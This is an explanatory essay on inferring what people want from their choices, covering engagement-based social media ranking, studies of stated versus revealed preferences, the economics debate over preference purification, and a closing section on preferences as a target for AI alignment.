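Developers can also prevent some errors. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and small trials to find out where the instructions confuse people. But they warn against defining a subjective idea so precisely that annotators have no room for judgement. In one study of television violence, annotators using strict definitions had high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

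## Separating what users click from what they want

Annotators know they are being asked for their judgement. People scrolling through a social media feed rarely think of themselves as giving one, but the platform still treats what they click, reply to and linger over as evidence of what they want. This is revealed preference on a very large scale, and it shows what can go wrong when nobody corrects for mistakes in people's choices.

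Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. An emptied bowl of salad is a more reliable sign that the guest wants more. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from misreading users, not from greed.

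### An impulsive system and a reflective one

The user in this model has two parts. An impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective system cares about how the user spends their time, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones (whether it deserves that authority is a separate question). The user sees one item after another, and four quantities describe what happens:

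- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, so that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

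A session has two stages. In the first, the reflective system wants the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W.

In the second stage, the reflective system would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook the impulsive system. The user sees at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each of these costs W and brings nothing. Together, the two stages give

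expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective system accounts for the temptation in advance, like the walker who takes a detour to avoid a donut shop. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

### Two feeds that hold people equally long

Suppose that W is 1 and v̄ is 3 in two invented feeds.

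| | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Feed B | 0.75 | 0.857 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

A platform that looks only at average session length can't tell these feeds apart, although one is worth ten times as much to its users as the other.

In Feed A, impulse plays no part. With p at zero, the second term drops out of both equations, and utility is simply the session length multiplied by v̄ − W. Longer sessions then mean happier users, as long as the average value of an item stays the same. (If it doesn't, even a user without impulses may stay longer and gain less, for instance by sitting through a series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered the question.)

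When users act partly on impulse, a session can get longer because the user is more interested or because the feed is harder to leave. The next table shows what happens if the platform changes only p in Feed A.

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement almost triples, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from visiting.

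Content with impulsive appeal may also be more enjoyable, so a platform shouldn't necessarily remove all of it. Suppose v̄ = 3 + p. Utility in Feed A then peaks at 24.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. If the platform instead maximises session length, sessions reach about 40 items and utility falls to zero.

All of this depends on assuming that the second-stage items are worthless. If users value the six extra items in Feed B at 3 each, like the first four, Feed B is as good as Feed A. Session lengths would be the same in both cases, so the platform can't use them to tell whether the extra items are mistakes.

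### What engagement-based ranking promotes

Platforms record many signals besides session length, but these also favour impulse. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so an algorithm that learns to predict behaviour mostly learns about those reactions.

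The platform also has to decide how much each signal counts. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified scoring formula in which the probability of a comment counts three times as much as the probability of a like. Take a post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of commenting on. On these two signals it scores 0.10 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.13. A post that annoys the user, with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment, scores 0.17 and goes higher in the feed. (The formula subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news, so platforms don't take every click at face value.)

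Something like this seems to happen on X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They compared each user's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to the algorithm giving replies much more weight than likes. Users reply far less often than they click "like", and the posts they reply to tend to clash with their values.

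Someone who argues with an infuriating post may be glad they did, in which case their reply wasn't a mistake. The platform errs by treating the reply as a request for more posts like that one.

In an earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24) than the most recent tweets.

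Even so, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Clicks therefore carried a little information about what users wanted in general but were misleading about politics. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so a platform that judged the timeline by time spent would have missed the problem.

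### Ranking by what people say

The obvious alternative is to use *stated preferences*, or what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted to see more like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These contained less anger, sadness and hostility than the algorithm's selection.

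However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets from the other side became rarer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell sharply, and the timeline no longer contained more tweets from the user's own side. But nobody used either timeline, and the algorithm had already picked half of the available tweets.

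In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested live recommendations with 6,488 people. One system personalised recommendations to people's actual preferences, and the other to what they would ideally prefer. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideals, but were more likely to feel better off and to say that their time was well spent. A platform that judged the two systems by clicks would have chosen the one that left people less satisfied.

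Ranking posts by people's broader values also produces very different feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the values expressed in posts from users' own X feeds, then ranked the posts by the values each user considered important. In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feed change. The new order was almost unrelated to X's original order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds. The two rankings therefore agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, when chance would give 50%.

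Participants could tell the new ranking from the original without labels, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. This doesn't show that the new ranking made them better off, since someone who values humility may not want to read posts about it.

A platform can also reduce unpleasant content without asking each user what they want. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month field experiment with about 20 million posts that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that enjoyment wasn't the reason much of the toxic content appeared, but the researchers, not the users, decided what counted as a better feed.

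### Do people mean what they say?

Clicks may reflect impulse, but what people say they want can also be biased. They may describe the person they would like to be, give the answer that sounds respectable, or not know what they will enjoy.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 said they wanted with how they behaved. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but in the mock feed they engaged with both about equally.

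This result can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers left out the four people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a kind of low-quality content and gave it one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a person with hardly any preference could easily qualify.

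In interviews, the participants then built a feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also mixed political views about as much as the engagement-based feed did, whereas ranking by stated preference had made the Twitter feeds more one-sided.

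One likely reason for the difference is that participants were choosing for someone else. Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. But this also makes it easy for participants to recommend a balanced mix of news that they wouldn't read themselves. The pool of posts was also already politically balanced, unlike the Twitter users' timelines.

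Khambatta and colleagues' result is open to a similar doubt. Someone who says they would ideally watch more documentaries, and is then shown them, may report that the time was well spent because they feel they ought to say so. The ranking and the test of its success would then both depend on the same self-image.

### Forecasting one's own taste in films

Psychologists have good reasons to doubt how well people know themselves. In a 2009 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. If that held for films, a recommender that learned from millions of other people should have little to gain from asking users what they want.

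Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this with data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. Between March 2023 and May 2024, its homepage asked members how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared these forecasts with predictions from MovieLens and from three models they had built using up to 33 million ratings.

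| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The three trained models | 0.54–0.59 | 0.72–0.73 | 64–67% |

Adding a member's forecast to all the information available to the models reduced the mean squared error by 26%. The members' advantage over the trained models in *ordering* films could be due to chance, since only 77 members had rated two films differently. The models also did at least as well as the members on old films with many ratings.

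Members may have stuck to their forecasts when they later rated the films. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier and apparently forgotten. Members' forecasts for these films had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which the forecasts couldn't have influenced. Selection is harder to rule out, because members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one, so most of the evidence concerns films they wanted to see.

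The result weakens the objection that people know themselves poorly, at least for films. But it doesn't directly compare statements with clicks, because the recommenders also learned from ratings, which are also statements. It also doesn't address conflicts between impulse and reflection, as when someone correctly predicts that they would give a documentary five stars but still puts on a sitcom every evening.

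Asking is also inefficient. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts, and their earlier forecasts about other films could not replace asking about the film in question.

### Which self to serve

A platform that discounts clicks has to decide by how much. Suppose it scores each item from 0 to 1 on how likely a user is to click on it and on how much the user says they want it. A sitcom gets 0.8 for clicks and 0.3 for stated preference, and a documentary gets 0.2 and 0.7. If the platform ranks items by a weighted average, with a weight of λ on stated preference and 1 − λ on clicks, the sitcom comes first when λ is below 0.6 and the documentary when it is above. Better click predictions and better surveys would make the scores more accurate, but the platform would still have to choose λ.

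The platform could let users set λ, much as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set the weights of their values. That would at least leave the decision to users. But a user who chooses the setting on a Sunday morning also chooses it for Friday night, when they are tired and want a sitcom.

What people want may not be stable. Brown also points out that asking people can create a preference, and the feed may influence what they think. *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right, while switching away from it had no comparable effect. So when a platform asks people what they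 want, its own ranking may have influenced their answers.

Even if users' answers were sincere and stable, a feed that followed them closely might be narrow. Epstein acknowledges in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that ranking by people's own values could do little more than echo their tastes.

### Telling a regretted click from a welcome indulgence

Two people might each watch 40 minutes of celebrity gossip before bed, one enjoying a lazy evening and the other unable to stop. Their viewing data would be the same, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other observations that could distinguish them.

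The platform can ask people after a session how happy they are with the time they spent, and compare the answers across sessions of different lengths. For the two invented feeds, the model predicts these average utilities:

| Session length | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 items | 20 | 3.3 |
| 20 items | 40 | −0.5 |
| 30 items | 60 | −7.7 |

Average session length was the same in both feeds, but long sessions were the best ones in Feed A and the worst in Feed B. A person who enjoys their lazy evenings should be at least as happy after a long session as after a short one. As with the canteen customer, it would help to ask the person again at another time, such as the next morning.

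Other observations don't rely as much on what people say about their feelings:

- *What happens at a pause.* If the feed stops for a moment and asks whether to continue, a person who is enjoying it carries on, and a person who was only hooked often leaves. In Feed B, a pause before a randomly chosen item would end the session about 60% of the time. As with any request to reconsider a choice, the wording must be neutral.
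- *How long people planned to stay.* Users of Feed B want four items on average and watch ten. The difference of six reveals the value of p. Making this difference as small as possible would be a poor goal, though, since people who never open the app have no regrets about it.
- *Who comes back.* If sessions get longer while people visit less often, the reflective system is probably staying away from something it can't control. People may also visit less because they have found a better app.
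- *Limits that people set for themselves.* If more users turn on break reminders as the feed becomes more engaging, some of the extra engagement is probably unwelcome. People who never set a limit may be content, or may not know that they can.
- *The effect of autoplay.* If starting the next video automatically increases the viewing of gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, impulse probably plays a larger part in the gossip.

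Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations depend on the designer's understanding of how a pause or autoplay affects people, which the designer can't get from the data alone. The observations can also conflict. A person might regret the gossip every morning, yet continue at every pause and never set a limit. They may be unable to resist, or they may enjoy their evenings and feel they ought to regret them.

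Because few people answer surveys, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide where to rely on clicks, rather than to rank every item. A platform could survey a small sample of users to find out where engagement and satisfaction rise together, and keep using clicks there. It would give clicks less weight for content where more engagement goes with less satisfaction. If gossip is in that group, people who enjoy it would see less of it because others regret it, unless the platform collects enough answers from each user to tell them apart.

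## Whether corrected preferences still belong to the person

A platform that shows people more documentaries because they say they want them can claim to be giving them what they really want. Everyone who corrects choices makes a similar claim. Economists use the term *preference purification* for reconstructing the preferences a person would have had without errors of reasoning and using them to judge how well the person is doing. Critics doubt that such preferences always exist. When a person has no such preferences, the corrected utility describes something other than the person's wishes.

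### The case for correction

Most choices are a means to an end. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing that it contains almonds. A waiter who knows about the allergy and serves the cake anyway respects the order but defeats its purpose, which was to enjoy lunch.

The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea its best-known form in 1977. A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones that show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. Their *true* preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought that social policy should satisfy the true ones. (He also excluded preferences that come from malice or envy, but that was a moral judgement, since a careful and well-informed person can be malicious.)

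Thaler and Sunstein adopt a similar standard in their 2008 book *Nudge*. As Infante and colleagues recount, Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which means as they would judge with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Working out that judgement is useful only if the standard is the person's own, because a canteen director who cared only about health could serve fruit without asking what a perfectly attentive customer would choose.

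The director also needs the customer's purified preference to be the same wherever the cake is placed. Suppose that, even without errors of reasoning, the customer would want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the cake is at the back. Then either arrangement would satisfy the customer once it was in place, and the director could not use the customer's preference to choose between them.

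### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Infante and colleagues argue that economists have no good reason to expect such a stable preference. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Purification treats a choice as an error if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the position of the cake.
2. An error is a departure from what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly.
3. Correct reasoning must therefore lead each person to a single ranking of the options, whatever the situation.
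4. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives any reason to think that it always does.

Economists who purify preferences try to work out what a person wants by removing the effects of error from their choices. They proceed as if each person contained an *inner rational agent*, which knows what it wants but has to act through a faulty psychological shell. The shell's faults are poor information, miscalculation and failure to carry out the agent's decisions.

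Psychologists can explain what people do without this agent. Suppose Joe picks whichever dessert is at the front. The display draws his attention to that dessert, and he gives more weight to the qualities he is attending to. This explains his choice of cake on one day and fruit on another equally well, but it doesn't identify one distribution of attention as correct.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking, as in the model of impulsive social media users. Infante and colleagues object that reflective thinking evolved later, on top of automatic processes that could already guide action. Reflective thinking may mainly help when those processes run into difficulty, in which case we can't assume it could rank every option by itself.

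### Would a perfect reasoner choose the same dessert every time?

To test the claim about reasoning, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit reveals what Joe really wants.

SuperReasoner knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts don't determine how much enjoyment his health is worth, and no known calculation does. He still shares Joe's inclination to choose whatever is at the front. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he can follow that inclination without breaking any rule of reasoning, and his choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

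It wouldn't help the director to insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and stick to it. An arbitrary ranking invented by an imaginary person is hardly something Joe already has.

Leonard Savage's change of mind about the Allais lotteries illustrates the difficulty. To decide which of his two answers was wrong, he considered a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept the safe option in his first answer and gave up the riskier option in his second. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they see no reason to regard it as the only correct solution. Savage trusted his inclination in the third case more than in the other two, but someone else might not.

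### Correction by formula

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed one of the most precise methods of purification in 2001. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, who earlier answered questions about medical gambles inconsistently. The doctor fits a model in which the patient treats a probability p as if it were some other number, w(p). To correct the patient's preferences, the doctor replaces w(p) with p and keeps the utilities. (The full method also removes loss aversion.)

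The Allais lotteries show what this does. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2.5 million a utility of 1.3, and that a 99% chance feels like 91%, an 11% chance like 20% and a 10% chance like 19%. If w is how large a chance feels, an option's value in this model is w(chance of at least $500,000) × 1 + w(chance of $2.5 million) × 0.3.

| | Value as the person weighs it | Value after correction |
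|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky option | 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.967 | 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 1.02 |
| Second choice, safer option | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0.19 + 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.247 | 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.13 |

The person starts with Savage's original answers. The formula reverses the first answer rather than the second, which is the one Savage reversed. With a utility of 1.08 for the larger prize, the formula would have reversed the second answer instead, as Savage did.

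Infante and colleagues question whether there is an error. People in these experiments know the probabilities because the experimenter has just told them. Someone who has read that the chance of winning nothing is 1% would say so if asked. Their choices suggest they had the probabilities wrong only if judged by a theory they weren't using.

The doctor still has to treat the patient, and for this purpose Infante and colleagues describe the method more modestly, as *regularisation*. An economist who models where unemployed people live has to assign one address to someone with two homes, and nobody thinks this shows where the person really lives. A doctor could likewise adjust the patient's answers to fit a usable model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted.

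### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a cautious form of purification, divided the critique into three objections and answered each. The first is that psychology provides no basis for purified preferences. Hausman answered by imagining a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts make it true that Joe would prefer fruit if he were free of his foibles, without requiring a second agent inside him.

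The second objection is that economists have little evidence of what purified preferences are. Hausman agrees that the evidence can be hard to get, but thinks it is sometimes available, for instance from experiments that present the options without bias. The third objection is that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying preferences that someone has reconstructed for them. Hausman replies that people can use their opportunities badly, so a concern for their welfare will compete with a concern for their freedom to choose. Unlike many economists, he treats purified preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, and doesn't think that being well off consists in satisfying them.

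In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that Hausman has understated their objection. They see no general reason to believe that purified preferences exist, not just that they are hard to find. On unbiased experiments, they note that people often choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is an obviously biased way to find out what they prefer.

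In their fuller version of the example, Joe values his health but also small pleasures, and thinks that a person can be too much of a slave to past resolutions. In front of the mirror, he looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he weighs the same considerations and decides that today the cake is worth it. If he had brought too little money to buy it, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman wants Joe himself to confirm what matters most to him, but Joe's answer depends on where he is when someone asks. Asking him which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because that answer may vary too.

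The two sides describe different people. If Joe says at the counter, hungry and looking at the cake, that he wishes he didn't want it, then his view is the same in both places and nobody has to decide which Joe to believe. Hausman's conclusion is reasonable for that Joe, but not for a Joe who changes his mind. An economist can find out which Joe a real customer resembles by asking the customer on several occasions, but not from the customer's regret alone.

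*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* looks for a firmer basis in people's lasting commitments. A preference is grounded in a person's values if it fits a plan based on a stable commitment that the person both endorses and feels. This would settle which preference is Joe's own if he has adopted a diet and means to keep to it. The test doesn't apply to every choice, and if Joe leaves room for spontaneity in his plans, he may still have to decide whether today is an exception.

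### Coherence instead of an inner agent

Later defenders of purification have tried to do without an inner agent by changing what they mean by rationality. *Procedural rationality* requires a person to arrive at their attitudes by correct reasoning. *Structural rationality* requires only that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they arose. Someone is structurally irrational if they intend to catch the last train and believe they must leave now to catch it, but don't intend to leave. They could fix this by reasoning, but a friend could also point out the mismatch.

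On this account, we start with the person's actual attitudes and change them as little as possible to make them coherent. The purified preferences are those the person would have after these changes. The original critique assumes that purified preferences must come from some capacity for flawless reasoning. On this account they need not, just as a room can be untidy without a tidy room hidden underneath.

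There may be several ways to make a person's intentions and beliefs coherent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose fruit, believes that the choice is up to him, and intends to have cake. He would become coherent by replacing the intention to have cake with an intention to have fruit, or by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, but they lead to opposite rankings of fruit and cake.

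Defenders can answer that health is generally good for people, so we should prefer the version of Joe who keeps his intention to stay healthy. If purified preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, we can legitimately combine them with other evidence. But we would then be choosing between the two versions based on general views about welfare, not on facts about Joe. It is also unclear that Joe was incoherent. Staying healthy rarely requires choosing fruit on any particular day, and a person who knows this can intend to stay healthy and eat the cake without contradiction.

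### When coherence does not select a ranking

Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that purification can fail even if rational people must have complete, transitive and stable preferences. This assumption is stronger than defenders of purification need. One of her examples is a choice between three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
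| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far away |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who compares two flats at a time and picks the one with more advantages prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. These preferences go round in a circle. The circle could cost them money, since an estate agent who charged a fee for every change of mind could keep them paying indefinitely. So they have a good reason to settle on a ranking. But reversing any one of the three comparisons breaks the circle, and each reversal puts a different flat first:

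- E, D, C if they reverse the comparison between C and E
- C, E, D if they reverse the comparison between C and D
- D, C, E if they reverse the comparison between D and E

Neither the rule that a person should have consistent preferences nor the idea of changing as little as possible favours any of these rankings. The person's underlying wishes may not favour one either, if they have never decided how much commuting a larger flat is worth. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that, because people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed any.

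A modeller who reports a single ranking anyway has filled the gap with something other than the person's preferences. Thoma sees signs of this in writing on nudging, which tends to presume that people really prefer the healthier option, and in methods like the one for the unconscious patient, which tend to impose neutrality towards risk. There may be good reasons to favour health, but a modeller who does so is no longer simply deferring to what people want. Thoma recommends either accepting that some options have no ranking, or saying openly that the ranking draws on other values and putting those values under democratic control.

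Her argument applies only where wishes are vague or conflict without a settled order of importance. It doesn't apply to the customer with the nut allergy, whose wish to avoid an allergic reaction is clear. Infante and colleagues also accept some corrections of this kind, such as for overpriced electricity. So the dispute concerns choices where people understand the options but the situation changes how they weigh them.

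### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, goes further. He argues that if people have no stable preferences to satisfy, economists should stop ranking options by how well they satisfy preferences and ask instead what people have the opportunity to choose. Under his *opportunity criterion*, a person is better off whenever they gain options and lose none. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens who have to live under shared rules, rather than to a planner who looks after them. People who know that their choices vary may still want the freedom to make them, and he expects them to take responsibility for what they choose.

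If the canteen stops serving cake, the customer in the example loses an opportunity whichever dessert they "really" prefer, so this verdict requires no error model. But the criterion is little help with the director's original problem, since moving the cake out of sight leaves the options unchanged as long as anyone can ask for it. It also doesn't rank a canteen that serves fruit and cake against one that serves fruit and yogurt, because neither set of options contains the other.

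The criterion is least convincing for people who want fewer options. Someone who takes a longer route to avoid a donut shop will not want another to open along that route, yet under the criterion the new shop is a gain. Addiction raises the same problem in a more serious form.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that Sugden's critique doesn't justify such a drastic step. She agrees that purified preferences face a dilemma. If they are real states of mind that people fail to act on, then every inconsistent choice is a case of weak will, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have nothing to do with what people want now. For example, a person who had all publicly available information might not want to read, but an ignorant person could still have an interest in learning.

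Her solution is to look at the desires from which people form their preferences, such as desires for health, flavour and low prices. A choice is a mistake if it serves these desires badly because the person has misunderstood the options. If the person understands the options and still chooses differently in different situations, we should presume that each choice is an acceptable way of balancing the desires. Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, fits this view well.

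For the canteen customer, this means that the lunches yield no ranking, because the customer sometimes took one dessert and sometimes the other when both were available. That is a problem for a modeller who wanted a utility function. Thoma also raises a doubt about her own position, which allows others to correct people's choice of means but not their aims. If we respect people's judgement about their aims even when they may be wrong, she asks, why not also respect their mistaken judgements about means?

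### An impossibility result

In *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) ask whether any general method could recover what is better for a person from inconsistent choices. Guilhem Lecouteux also co-wrote the critique of the inner rational agent. Their argument uses four axioms about *contexts*, which are features that influence a choice even though the theorist considers them irrelevant. The wording below follows a later version of the argument, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026).

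| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | A can be better for the person than B only if they choose A over B in at least one context. If they do so in every context, A is better. |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person makes the same choices in every context. |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context. |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them. |

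The axioms are consistent for people who choose the same way in every context, and normative individualism and behavioural context-independence then imply the other two. But some customers might always choose cake when it is in sight and fruit when it isn't. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for them in the first context and fruit in the second. Normative context-independence implies that the same dessert is better in both, so these axioms can't both hold. Normative individualism doesn't settle which dessert is better, because these customers choose each of them in some context.

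Purification keeps normative context-independence and gives up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this trade-off is hard to justify for people whose choices vary with context, the same people whose preferences seem to need purifying. They conclude that a general strategy for finding true preferences might be impossible.

The word "impossibility" in their subtitle is too strong for this simple contradiction, which still allows a particular choice to be corrected when there is separate evidence of a mistake. The contradiction also depends on classifying the sight of the cake as irrelevant, and the choices alone can't show whether that is right.

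### The values behind each method

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) conclude that anyone who infers welfare from inconsistent choices relies on values and should state them. They compare several approaches, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's proposal to measure welfare by adding up pleasure and pain moment by moment. The table applies four of them to the customer whose choice depends on the display.

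| Approach | What is better for the customer? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | No answer, unless one of the choices rests on a misunderstanding | A ranking of every pair of options |
| Thaler and Sunstein | What the customer would choose without errors | Consumer sovereignty |
| Sugden | Whatever the customer chooses each time | A stable ranking |
| Kahneman | Whichever dessert brings more pleasure on that occasion | Both consumer sovereignty and a stable ranking |

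Even measuring pleasure requires a value judgement about whether to count the pleasure people feel at the time or the pleasure they remember afterwards. Kahneman later moved towards giving memory more importance.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev favour a value they call *consumer autonomy*. Under this value, we should not automatically assume that a choice shows what is better for a person if something irrelevant influenced it without their knowledge. A theorist who suspects such an influence should tell the person about it instead of guessing what they would have chosen without it. In the canteen, that means telling customers that people take more cake when they can see it.

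Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that the person should accept the influence as well as know about it, since a customer may know that the display tempts them and give in anyway. People often accept such influences. *Do I contradict myself?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone whose favourite film depends on their mood. They would like more control over their moods, but they don't want to lose them just to have one favourite film. However, whether someone accepts an influence can also depend on context. Joe may accept the pull of the cake at the counter but reject it in front of the mirror.

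### Are preferences the right target for AI systems?

Developers who train an AI model on human judgements usually treat people's preferences as the target and their errors as obstacles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. In the usual view, which they call "preferentist", people more or less maximise a utility function, rational agents ought to do so, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many people.

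Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function records only the result. A reward model may learn that annotators scored one condolence letter higher than another without learning what makes a letter kind, so it may misjudge an unusual case. A single score also works only if people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that leave some options unranked, and would use reward models only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades.

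Their other main objection applies even if the developer could correct every error. A person's preferences change over time and conflict between situations, so "satisfy this person's preferences" doesn't specify what a general-purpose assistant should do. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, much as a good doctor or teacher follows professional standards and does more than carry out requests.

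Suppose a user who has resolved to eat less sugar asks an AI assistant to order cake. A system that tries to satisfy the user's true preferences has to work out whether the request is a mistake. A good assistant can order the cake without knowing whether the resolution or the request reflects the user's real self. If the user had asked for reminders, it might also mention the resolution.

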